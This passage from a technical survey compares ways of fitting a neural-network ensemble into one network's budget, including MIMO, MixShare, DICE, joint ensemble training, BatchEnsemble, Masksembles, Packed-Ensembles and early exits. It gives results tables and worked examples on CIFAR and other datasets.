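Havasi and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR with two to four subnetworks, but Ramé and colleagues found that two worked best on the same architecture. Going from two to three subnetworks lowered each member's accuracy by 2.1 points in MIMO and 2.8 in Cut-MixMo, and the ensemble's accuracy generally fell despite the extra prediction.

MIMO's sensitivity to weight penalties also suggests that capacity is the limit. Havasi and colleagues found this sensitivity with penalties on both squared and absolute weights. The absolute-weight penalty drives many weights to almost exactly zero, so they could also plot performance against the share of weights that remained, and they found the same pattern.

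The best M may also depend on the task and the metric. In *SAE*, Ferianc, Fan and Rodrigues (2024) searched automatically over networks with one to four inputs and varying numbers of early exits, which are extra output layers partway through the network. On Tiny ImageNet, two inputs gave the best average accuracy and four gave the best ECE. On PneumoniaMNIST, a small set of chest X-rays, one input was best for classification performance and four were best for a class-by-class version of ECE. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, two inputs were best for classification and one was best for calibration.

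Ferianc and colleagues attribute the variation to capacity, since an easy task leaves room for more predictors. This explanation fits the calibration result but not the classification result on the chest X-rays, which they consider an easy task. Their figures are averages over whichever configurations the search tried, and the number of exits changed along with the number of inputs, so we can't isolate the effect of M from them. In *MIMMO*, a related design, Ferianc and Rodrigues (2023) report that adding early exits to MIMO lets the network fit more predictors.

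### The effect of width

Ramé and colleagues varied the width of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 while keeping M = 2 and b = 4 for Cut-MixMo. (At width 10, this sweep gives slightly different NLLs for the single networks from those in their main comparison, 0.750 instead of 0.739 and 0.644 instead of 0.648.)

| Width | Accuracy: ordinary | CutMix | Cut-MixMo | Calibrated NLL: ordinary | CutMix | Cut-MixMo |
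|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.4% | 78.1% | 75.7% | 0.921 | 0.815 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 78.0% | 80.7% | 79.8% | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 78.8% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 79.8% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 0.813 | 0.686 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 81.6% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 0.750 | 0.644 | 0.535 |
| 14 | 82.0% | 84.3% | 85.8% | 0.730 | 0.645 | 0.527 |

At width 2, Cut-MixMo is less accurate than the ordinary network but has a much lower NLL after temperature scaling. Because both networks were scaled, a general reduction in confidence can't explain the difference. Patches aren't the main cause either, because Linear-MixMo reached an NLL of 0.841 at this width without them. Averaging two weak predictors apparently still reduces the confidence of some mistakes in a way that a single temperature can't.

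Even so, a single CutMix network of the same width is a better choice when the network is this small, because it does better on both measures and takes a quarter of the computation to train. Cut-MixMo overtakes it on NLL at width 3 and on accuracy at about width 4, and its lead in accuracy grows to 1.5 points at width 14. The CutMix network hardly improves beyond width 10, so the second subnetwork is most useful where extra width does little for a single predictor.

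### Letting the subnetworks share features

In *Reconciling feature sharing and multiple predictions with MIMO Vision Transformers*, Sun writes that convolutional MIMO networks are limited because their subnetworks cannot share features. Sun and colleagues tried to remove this limit with a method called MixShare.

A channel can serve both output layers only if it is clear which image its feature comes from. Patch mixing makes this possible, because each position in the final feature maps mostly describes the image that occupied that position in the mix. Unmixing reuses the mask **M** from the input to separate the final features $F$ again:

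$$F_1 = \mathbf{M} \odot F, \qquad F_2 = (1-\mathbf{M}) \odot F$$

The first output layer takes $F_1$ as input and the second takes $F_2$. Both can now use a channel that responds to fur, each at the positions of its own image.

Unmixing alone made training unstable. The two encoders started from different random weights, so a channel might encode horizontal edges in the first image and vertical edges in the second. A later layer then couldn't use that channel the same way for both images. Sun and colleagues fixed this by giving both encoders the same starting weights. Starting weights that were only proportional to each other performed equally well.

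They trained networks of width 2 and 5 on CIFAR-100 with b = 2, three times each. "Member" is the average accuracy of the individual subnetworks.

| | Width 2: ensemble | Member | Sharing rate | Width 5: ensemble | Member | Sharing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMo | 74.8% | 71.6% | 4.9% | 81.9% | 79.4% | 8.2% |
| Unmixing | 69.7% | 69.7% | 99.1% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 98.8% |
| Unmixing, aligned encoders | 79.0% | 79.0% | 99.4% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
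| MixShare, partial | 73.3% | 71.5% | 60.6% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 60.0% |
| MixShare, fadeout | 79.0% | 76.7% | 64.4% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 62.7% |

With unmixing alone, the accuracy at width 2 had a standard deviation of 15.4 points between runs. Aligned encoders reduced this to 0.1 and made each member 7.4 points more accurate than in MixMo. But the members became identical, probably for the same reason as in a naive multi-head network, so averaging them gained nothing.

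Sun and colleagues therefore tried two ways of sharing only some features. Partial unmixing applies the mask to a fixed quarter of the final feature maps. Fadeout unmixing starts with the full mask and gradually weakens it, replacing **M** with

$$\mathbf{M} + r\,(1-\mathbf{M}), \qquad r = \min(1, \text{epoch}/100)$$

At epoch 50, each output layer receives the positions from its own image at full strength and those from the other image at half strength. From epoch 100 on, it receives both at full strength, as in MixMo, so the subnetworks have to develop separate features to tell the images apart.

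The two variants ended with similar sharing rates, but fadeout had much stronger members, so the rate alone doesn't determine how well sharing works. Averaging still helped fadeout, by 2.3 points at width 2 and 0.8 at width 5. But the restored diversity did little more than make up for its members being weaker than the fully shared ones. Its ensembles were no more accurate than the fully shared networks at width 2, and only 0.3 points more accurate at width 5, which is within the variation between runs.

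The gain over a single network is also small. Ramé and colleagues' single networks trained with CutMix reached 78.1% at width 2 and 82.6% at width 5, compared with 79.0% and 82.4% for MixShare with fadeout, which was trained with every image repeated. Sun and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the remaining diversity improves NLL or calibration.

*Adapting Multi-Input Multi-Output schemes to Vision Transformers*, a later paper by Sun, Masson and colleagues, calls unmixing "unwieldy" in convolutional networks and notes that it often leads to identical subnetworks. Their transformer shares its early blocks between the subnetworks and separates them only near the end. On CIFAR-100 without mixing augmentation, its subnetworks were 79.9% accurate, against 69.8% in a direct transformer version of MIMO. They were also less diverse, with an error ratio of 0.37 instead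 of 0.68, and averaging them added 0.8 points of accuracy instead of 3.2.

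## Does training the members to differ from one another help?

The members of a MIMO network differ because they train on unrelated images, and MixShare's results show how easily they become identical once they share features. A more direct approach is to reward difference in the loss. But two good classifiers have to agree on most images, so penalising agreement between their predictions partly penalises them for being right. With DICE, Rame and Cord try to avoid this by penalising similarity in the members' features rather than in their predictions. They want the members "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons".

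### Penalising what two members share beyond the label

The penalty uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two quantities are independent. For two coins that always land the same way, it is ln 2 = 0.69.

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and half of each stand on grass. Two members extract features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ from the same image, and both features encode the animal and whether it stands on grass. The features then share two bits of information, so $I(Z_1;Z_2) = 1.39$ nats. Sharing information about the grass is harmful because an unusual background can mislead both members at once, but the animal is what both members are supposed to predict.

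A penalty on $I(Z_1;Z_2)$ doesn't distinguish between these. After one member stops encoding the grass, $I(Z_1;Z_2)$ is still 0.69, and training can reduce it further only by making a member worse at recognising the animal. DICE therefore penalises $I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)$, the information that the features share once the label Y is known. Among cats alone, the animal is known, so only the grass contributes. This conditional information is 0.69 when both members encode the grass and zero when one of them stops encoding it.

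With X for the image, the full objective to minimise is

$$-\big[I(Y;Z_1)+I(Y;Z_2)\big] + \gamma\big[I(X;Z_1|Y)+I(X;Z_2|Y)\big] + \delta\, I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)$$

The first bracket rewards features that predict the label, and in practice it is each member's usual classification loss. The second penalises any other information a member retains about the image. To implement this, each member outputs a mean and a variance for every feature, and the loss pulls them towards a learned centre for the image's class. The last term applies to every pair of members, so an ensemble of four has six pairs.

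### The discriminator

Nobody can compute $I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)$ directly for features with 64 or more dimensions, so Rame and Cord estimate it with a small extra network, the discriminator. It receives a class label and a pair of features, one from each member. In this simplified account, half of the pairs come from the same image and the other half from two different images of the same class. The discriminator outputs the probability w that the pair comes from one image.

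If the members share nothing except the class, the two kinds of pair look alike and the best possible output is w = 0.5. If both encode the grass, features from one image always agree about it, while features from two images agree only half the time. An agreeing pair is then twice as likely to come from one image, so w = 2/3. The members' penalty is the average of

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

over same-image pairs. That gives ln 2 = 0.69 here, exactly the conditional information from before, and zero when w = 0.5.

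Training alternates between four steps that make the discriminator better at spotting same-image pairs and one step that trains the members to make this harder while still classifying correctly. The exact formula for the information has another term, computed on the different-image pairs, but Rame and Cord dropped it because it encouraged false correlations and did not increase diversity. The redundancy penalty was unstable without the compression term. The penalty's strength, δ, also needs tuning. A value of 0.2 worked best for four members, and 0.6 made them too diverse.

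None of these extra components are needed after training, but the ensemble still takes more computation than one network. In the version of DICE that needs less computation, the members are branches that share the early layers but each have their own last block and output layer. Four branches of a ResNet-32 need 0.28 billion operations per image, twice as many as a single network.

### Results on CIFAR

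On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-32, the accuracies were:

| | Operations (billions) | Ordinary training | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.14 | 71.28% | 71.31% |
| 4 branches | 0.28 | 76.78% | 77.51% |
| 7 branches | 0.40 | 77.52% | 78.44% |
| 4 separate networks | 0.56 | 77.38% | 77.92% |
| 5 separate networks | 0.70 | 77.82% | 78.41% |
| 7 separate networks | 0.98 | 78.36% | 79.05% |

Four branches trained with DICE matched seven ordinary branches, and five separate networks trained with DICE matched seven ordinary ones. Four DICE branches were also about as accurate as four ordinary separate networks, with half the operations. But most of the improvement over a single network comes from using branches, which adds 5.5 points, while DICE adds 0.7.

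In an ablation with four branches, ordinary branches reached 76.71%, the compression term alone 76.98%, compression with an unconditional penalty on shared information 77.30%, and DICE, which conditions that penalty on the label, 77.51%. Conditioning on the label therefore adds about 0.2 points, roughly the standard deviation between runs. The direction of this difference fits the theory, since the unconditional penalty produced equal diversity but weaker members.

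The gain was larger for three branches of a ResNet-110 (80.54% to 81.67%) and smaller on CIFAR-10 (94.75% to 95.01% for four ResNet-32 branches). For five separate ResNet-110s it was only about 0.1 points (81.7% to 81.82%), and the 81.7% comes from Ashukha and colleagues, not from a matched run.

### Better NLL, worse ECE

Rame and Cord measured uncertainty on the four-branch networks before and after temperature scaling. They included ADP, an earlier method that trains members to differ in their predictions for the classes they do not rank first.

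| | NLL | ECE | Fitted temperature | NLL, scaled | ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary branches | 0.855 | 7.45% | 1.31 | 0.810 | 1.60% |
| ADP | 1.085 | 21.14% | 0.64 | 0.851 | 2.99% |
| DICE | 0.806 | 4.05% | 1.11 | 0.798 | 2.59% |

DICE looks clearly better calibrated than the ordinary branches only before temperature scaling. The ordinary branches were overconfident, and a single fitted temperature corrects most of that, lowering their NLL to 0.810, almost level with unscaled DICE. When both are scaled, DICE's advantage in NLL shrinks from 0.049 to 0.012, and its ECE is a percentage point worse.

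NLL also rewards accuracy, and DICE was 0.8 points more accurate. DICE's probabilities are slightly more informative about which class is right, but its confidence in the top class matches its success rate less closely. On these figures, DICE is the better choice for overall probabilities, though someone who acts whenever confidence passes 90% might prefer the ordinary branches.

The size of the ECE difference is uncertain because the table has no error bars, Rame and Cord found that ECE depended heavily on δ, and a related measure with adaptive bins improved slightly (from 0.00178 to 0.00170). The results don't show that DICE improves calibration more than temperature scaling does.

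ADP was also more accurate than ordinary training, but it made the ensemble severely underconfident, and its NLL was still worse after scaling. One would expect both problems from forcing apart the members' predictions instead of their features.

Results for out-of-distribution detection are mixed. The measure is the chance that a random CIFAR-100 image gets higher confidence than a random outside image. After temperature scaling, DICE raised it from 74.0% to 75.2% for crops from Tiny ImageNet but lowered it from 79.3% to 77.0% for crops from LSUN, a collection of scenes. Members' features are more predictable from each other on unfamiliar images, so the discriminator can be kept at test time and its output used to reduce confidence. This gave 77.9% for Tiny ImageNet and 79.2% for LSUN, both higher than with DICE alone, but required extra computation.

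### Training on the averaged prediction

DICE and MIMO both give every member its own classification loss. It seems more natural to compute one loss on the averaged prediction, since that is what the ensemble outputs. Doing so rewards diversity automatically. The ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus the gain from averaging, and that gain is a measure of their disagreement. A weight β connects the two ways of training:

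$$L_\beta = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{members}} + \beta\,L_{\text{ensemble}} = L_{\text{members}} - \beta\,(L_{\text{members}} - L_{\text{ensemble}})$$

At β = 0 the members train independently, and at β = 1 only their average matters. Several groups have trained ensembles of separate networks this way. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, used DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, and Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, ran ImageNet experiments with three and five ResNet-18s respectively. In a common notation, their accuracies were:

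| Ensemble | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 small DenseNets, CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 70.4% |
| 4 larger DenseNets, CIFAR-100 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| 3 ResNet-18s, ImageNet | 71.5% | 71.1% | 70.2% | – |
| 5 ResNet-18s, ImageNet | 68.1% | – | – | 62.7% |

Only the small DenseNets gained from any reward for diversity. Jeffares and colleagues compared independent training (β = 0) with joint training (β = 1) on seven other ImageNet architectures, and joint training did worse on all seven, by 4 to 14 points.

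The exception is very weak members, which do benefit from being trained to differ. Webb and colleagues trained 256 networks of four hidden units each to classify pictures of clothing. Independent training gave an error of 16.3%, while training with β = 0.95 gave 10.3%, nearly as good as one large network with the same number of parameters. Each network is too small to do the task alone, so they have to divide it up.

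### Why strong networks lose

Abe and colleagues tested how the effect of rewarding diverse predictions depends on network size, using 574 ensembles and four different rewards. The rewards improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. They harmed 61% of the ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. The pattern was the same for NLL, Brier score and ECE.

Their explanation is that a large network is already confident and correct on most images. If four members all give the true class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree only if at least one of them lowers it. A useful reward would create disagreement only on the images that the ensemble gets wrong, but there is no way to tell during training which test images those will be. Abe and colleagues found that the extra disagreement was mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. Penalising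 diversity, by contrast, left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

The argument implies exceptions, and experiments confirmed them. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and training members to differ helped large networks. Training with softened labels, which discourages extreme confidence, also reduced the harm.

The study leaves out methods that act on features, so it doesn't directly contradict DICE. Whether a method acts on features or predictions seems to matter, because DICE helped networks of 0.5 to 1.7 million parameters, while rewarding diversity in predictions already hurt Webb and colleagues' larger DenseNets, which have about 0.8 million each. Nobody seems to have tested DICE's penalty on networks that Abe and colleagues would call large.

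### Collusion or starvation?

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the steep fall in accuracy near β = 1 to "learner collusion". The loss of confident predictions doesn't explain why the fall is so steep. Suppose the right answer to a regression problem is 10 and two members predict 9 and 11. If their predictions drift to 5 and 15, the average is still 10 and the measured diversity grows from 1 to 25, but neither member has learned anything. On new data, the larger errors may no longer cancel.

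On four regression datasets, diversity rose sharply as β approached 1. Subtracting a constant offset from each member's output removed about half of this diversity without changing the ensemble's predictions. Leaving out a few members at test time hurt performance far more near β = 1, as expected if the ensemble relies on its members' errors cancelling. On CIFAR, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss.

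Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, object that drifting apart brings no net benefit. In the example, diversity and the members' average squared error both rise by 24, so the joint loss stays at zero. They are right that the loss permits collusion but does not reward it. This also explains why the problem occurs mainly near β = 1. At β = 0.9, the same drift raises the loss from 0.1 to 2.5, which is enough to prevent it.

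They also report a case where joint training works. The task is identifying speech sounds from magnetic recordings of the brain, which are so noisy that one has to combine many recordings of the same sound. Averaging the logits of 100 recordings before computing the loss gave a balanced accuracy of 64.1%, against 11.3% for training on single recordings and averaging the probabilities afterwards. Joint training also tended to improve calibration for groups of recordings and worsen it for single recordings. The order reversed in one of the seven settings, recognising imagined digits.

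This is weaker evidence against collusion than it appears. One network with one set of weights processes all the recordings, so it can't give "member 1" a positive offset and "member 2" a matching negative one. Such offsetting is the simplest form of collusion and the form that Jeffares and colleagues measured.

A newer explanation places the failure in the optimisation itself. Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, point out that when an ensemble averages probabilities, the joint loss weights each member's gradient on an example by its share of the probability given to the true answer:

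$$r_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}$$

If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 to the correct answer, they get 98.9% and 1.1% of the training signal, so the member that most needs correcting gets almost none. With β below 1, every member gets at least (1 − β)/M of the signal, however bad its prediction.

Lin and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with ensembles of eight adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. With Qwen3-4B, the ensemble's NLL on the training data was 0.261 at β = 1, 0.020 at β = 0.9 and 0.004 at β = 0. Joint training (β = 1) optimises this training NLL directly but gave the worst value, which poor generalisation can't explain. With Llama 3.2-3B, three of the eight adapters answered every question in one benchmark with the same letter. On new questions, the Llama ensemble's NLL was 0.610 at β = 1 and 0.427 at β =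 0.9, and the jointly trained ensemble was underconfident by 12 percentage points. On three of the four language models, a β strictly between 0 and 1 gave the best NLL on new questions, although they trained each setting only once.

This kind of starvation happens only when the members' probabilities are averaged. Joint training also failed when Webb and colleagues averaged logits, which sends the same gradient to every member's logits. In their larger networks, one member became accurate early and the others stayed poor. Once one member's logits are large enough to determine the average, the loss is small and no member receives much training signal. The accounts therefore apply to different ways of averaging, and collusion may still make performance on new data worse. They lead to the same remedy, which is to keep a separate loss for each member.

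### Members that share their layers

Most of this evidence concerns separate networks, which already differ because of their random starts. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* describes this natural diversity as often sufficient. Output layers on a shared body lack it, as the naive multi-head network showed. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) argues for an explicit penalty when several output layers read the features of one frozen network. Its loss encourages disagreement only away from clean, familiar data. This avoids the problem Abe and colleagues identified, because confident correct predictions can stay as they are.

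A cruder penalty can ruin a shared network's accuracy. In *Virtual neural networks* (2026), which trains many subnetworks simultaneously, adding a diversity loss left accuracy at the level of random guessing, and the subnetworks became diverse without it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) guards against such failures in language models by training the members one after another. It also applies the penalty only to the most probable prediction, because distributions over a large vocabulary can differ in many ways that aren't useful.

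## What other designs fit an ensemble into one network's budget?

A MIMO network relies on training to keep its subnetworks separate in shared layers. Other designs build the separation into the network, take predictions from several depths, or create the members after training. These designs also save different resources. Some need little extra memory but still do as much arithmetic as M networks. Readers can easily miss this because the papers on these designs also use the term "single forward pass".

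### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all members the same weight matrix W in each layer. Member i also has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ with one number per input of the layer and $s_i$ with one per output. Its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The product $r_i s_i^\top$ is a matrix of rank one, so it scales whole rows and whole columns. With $r_1 = (1, 2)$ and $s_1 = (1, 0.5)$, for example,

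$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 6 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

For a second member, the vectors $r_2 = (2, 1)$ and $s_2 = (1, 1)$ double the first row and leave the second unchanged. No choice of vectors can double the 4 without changing at least one of the other three weights.

The network multiplies the layer's inputs by $r_i$, applies $W$, and multiplies the outputs by $s_i$, so it never has to build $W_i$. In a convolution the vectors have one number per channel, so in a layer with 640 input and 640 output channels each member adds 1,280 numbers to 3.7 million shared weights. A ResNet-32 with four members needed 10% more parameters than a single network.

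To classify an image, the program puts M copies of it into the batch, one per member. The copies go through W together, which suits a processor with spare capacity, and Wen and colleagues report a threefold speed-up for four members. But the number of operations still grows M-fold. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues counted 2.22 billion multiply-adds for four members on a ResNet-18 in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), as many as for four separate networks, compared with 0.56 billion for MIMO. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the element-wise products as the only additional computation, which is true for each copy of the image but leaves out the computation added by processing M copies.

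Training can either repeat every image M times or divide each batch among the members. Wen and colleagues divided the batches and trained for 50% more iterations than for the single network. They used a ResNet-32 with four times the usual number of filters:

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.31% | 78.32% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.72% | 78.89% |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 95.94% | 80.32% |
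| 4 separate networks | 96.30% | 81.02% |

BatchEnsemble achieved about three quarters of the deep ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100, though some of that gain may come from the longer training. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was better calibrated than dropout as the corruption became more severe.

### How different are BatchEnsemble's members?

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026) found that BatchEnsemble gave almost none of the benefits of an ensemble. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with four members per ensemble, four passes for dropout and five random seeds per method. Each BatchEnsemble member trained on every image.

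They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is zero for identical members, and 0.10 for two members that give two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The columns headed "corrupted" are for the most severe of the five levels of damage.

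| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Divergence | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |

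BatchEnsemble is close to the single network in every column, and its members disagree about a twentieth as much as those of the deep ensemble. It also detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the single network. The chance that a CIFAR-10 image got higher confidence than a photograph of a house number was 89.3% for the single network, 88.8% for BatchEnsemble and 92.4% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble saved little training time, taking 61 minutes against 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

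A second experiment used a small fully connected network on handwritten digits. After training, the members' weights pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The researchers drew the starting scaling factors from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives two members a starting similarity of about 0.64. Training therefore seems to have made the members more similar.

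The paper explains the lack of diversity by counting parameters. For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, four members have mn + 4(m + n) parameters instead of 4mn, so they can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings open to four separate networks. This count alone doesn't prove that the members must behave alike, but the form of the restriction also matters. The digit network's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so scaling a unit by a positive factor has the same effect before the ReLU as after it. Apart from the biases, a member with positive factors can therefore only strengthen or weaken the shared units. A negative factor, however, makes a unit respond to inputs that previously left it at zero.

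The starting factors may therefore be important. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* notes that they are known to affect performance, and compares factors close to 1 with factors that are randomly +1 or −1. With random signs, the members' weights start with a similarity of about zero. The paper also gives each member its own batch normalization layers, which standardise the scale of each channel.

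*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* attributes its disagreement with Wen and colleagues mainly to scale, since their networks were larger and trained for several times as many epochs. It suggests that much of the gain Wen and colleagues reported came from capacity, not ensembling. But their single network was as wide as their BatchEnsemble, so width alone can't explain the two-point difference between them on CIFAR-100. Extra capacity may instead allow the members to differ more. BatchEnsemble did improve calibration on CIFAR-100 with the large Wide ResNet used by Havasi and colleagues.

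Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about BatchEnsemble on other kinds of data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, they compared it with deep ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series. For the time series, they built the scaling vectors into a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble on most measures and sometimes beat it.

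In one of their tests, on California house prices, they removed the extreme values of two features from the training data and included them in the test data. The typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both ensembles, and to 0.54 for a single network. The predicted variance due to disagreement between members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 in BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 in the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's members clearly disagreed on unfamiliar inputs, but only about a fifth as much as the deep ensemble's.

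Blørstad and colleagues suspect that BatchEnsemble has trouble learning diverse members in convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position of an image. They acknowledge that this can't explain the result on handwritten digits, where the network had no convolutions. The amount of data could also matter. Wen and colleagues found the members about as diverse as separate networks when training data were scarce, and argued that the weights then stay close to their random starting values. Four of the seven datasets here have fewer than 4,000 rows. But dataset size isn't a full explanation either, because BatchEnsemble also did best on the largest dataset, a census table with 48,842 rows.

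*TabM* (2024), by Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, applies the method to prediction on tabular data and gives each member its own bias, so each member adds 3d parameters to a layer of width d. According to Blørstad and colleagues, that work examined accuracy and efficiency but not uncertainty.

### Masksembles

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), by Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, replaces the random masks of Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed set of binary masks, each defining a lasting member of the ensemble. The user chooses the number of masks, the number of ones in each and the average overlap between them.

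For two members and a layer of eight channels, the masks could be:

| First member | Second member | Channels in common |
|---|---|---|
| 11110000 | 00001111 | none |
| 11111100 | 00111111 | 4 of each member's 6 |
| 11111111 | 11111111 | all |

The members behave like separate small networks in the first row and are identical in the last. Using many overlapping masks approximates Monte Carlo dropout, so the method covers a range between dropout and a deep ensemble.

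If the masks in Masksembles are disjoint, each of four members gets only a sixteenth of the weights between two masked layers, which is as wasteful as the separate channels of a MIMO network. Overlapping masks give each member more capacity but make the members more alike. Havasi and colleagues' input repetition involves the same trade-off. The designer sets the overlap directly in Masksembles, but in MIMO it results from training.

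The Masksembles paper reports uncertainty estimates on a par with those of deep ensembles, with much less computation. But each member needs its own pass with its own mask. Laurent and colleagues counted as many multiply-adds for Masksembles as for a deep ensemble of the same ResNet-18, so by that count its saving is in memory.

### Packed-Ensembles

If the masks are disjoint, the weights between channels of different members have no effect, so a network can leave them out and compute all the members side by side in one pass. Laurent and colleagues do this with grouped convolutions. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups, and each output channel depends only on the input channels in its own group, rather than on all of them as in an ordinary convolution. If each member has its own group in every layer, neither features nor gradients pass between members.

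Dividing a network in this way would leave each member very thin, so the method first multiplies the width by a factor α. Each member then has α/M times the original number of channels. A second setting, γ, divides each member's own channels into further groups, which saves more weights. A layer with $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $C_{\text{out}}$ output channels and kernels of k by k pixels has

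$$M \times \frac{\alpha C_{\text{in}}}{M} \times \frac{\alpha C_{\text{out}}}{M} \times \frac{k^2}{\gamma}$$

weights. An ordinary layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and 3-by-3 kernels has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864. With M = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, each member has 2 × 64 / 4 = 32 channels, so the total is 4 × 32 × 32 × 9 = 36,864, exactly the same. Other settings give:

| α | γ | Channels per member | Weights in the layer |
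|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 9,216 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 18,432 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 36,864 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 147,456 |

With γ = 1, setting α = √M keeps the number of weights unchanged, and α = M gives a full deep ensemble. Laurent and colleagues used α = 2 and γ = 2 for most of their CIFAR experiments, so their ensembles of four had fewer parameters than a single ordinary network.

Four MIMO subnetworks with separate channels would have 16 of the 64 channels each, and three quarters of the layer's weights would be close to zero. Packed-Ensembles doesn't store those near-zero weights and uses the saved parameters to widen each member to 32 channels, which gives it four times as many weights as a MIMO subnetwork. The feature maps then have 4 × 32 = 128 channels instead of 64, so they take up twice as much memory while the network runs.

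The architecture already separates the members, so they need no special training data. All of them can receive the same image, which lets the first layer be an ordinary convolution. They then see the training data in the same order, unlike the members of a deep ensemble, but Laurent and colleagues found that this did no harm. The random starting weights evidently make the members diverse enough.

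With γ = 1, Packed-Ensembles is a deep ensemble of narrower networks that run together. Every member has to learn its own edge and texture detectors, a drawback that Sun and colleagues criticised in MIMO. Laurent and colleagues report that it performs similarly to a full-size deep ensemble on CIFAR.

### Early exits

The extra output layers in an early-exit network are usually there for speed, since the network can stop processing an easy image at the first exit where its confidence is high enough. This requires reliable confidence estimates at every exit. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a probabilistic treatment of such networks improved accuracy and calibration on the image datasets CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Caltech-256.

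Averaging the exits' predictions turns them into an ensemble. This takes one pass through the whole network, and the additional output layers can be small. The predictions differ because early exits have only simple features to use, while late exits have more abstract ones. But the late features are computed from the early ones, so the exits can easily share mistakes, and the first exits tend to be weak.

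In MIMMO, Ferianc and Rodrigues combined early exits with MIMO. With M inputs and D exits, including the final one, a pass yields M × D predictions. The network learns a weight $\theta_m^d$ for each exit, and the weights for one input sum to 1. The final prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \theta_m^d\, p_m^d(y \mid x)$$

Their CIFAR-100 results for M = 2 and D = 4 were:

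| | Operations (millions) | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 110 | 52% | 3.94 | 0.36 |
| Two separate networks | 220 | 56% | 2.87 | 0.20 |
| Early exits only | 110 | 56% | 1.74 | 0.15 |
| MIMO | 110 | 47% | 3.53 | 0.22 |
| MixMo | 110 | 53% | 2.06 | 0.17 |
| MIMMO | 173 | 61% | 1.50 | 0.14 |

MIMMO has the best results but uses 57% more operations than a single network. On test images altered by changes such as rotation and reduced contrast, it reached 31% accuracy with an ECE of 0.21, compared with 27% and 0.37 for two separate networks.

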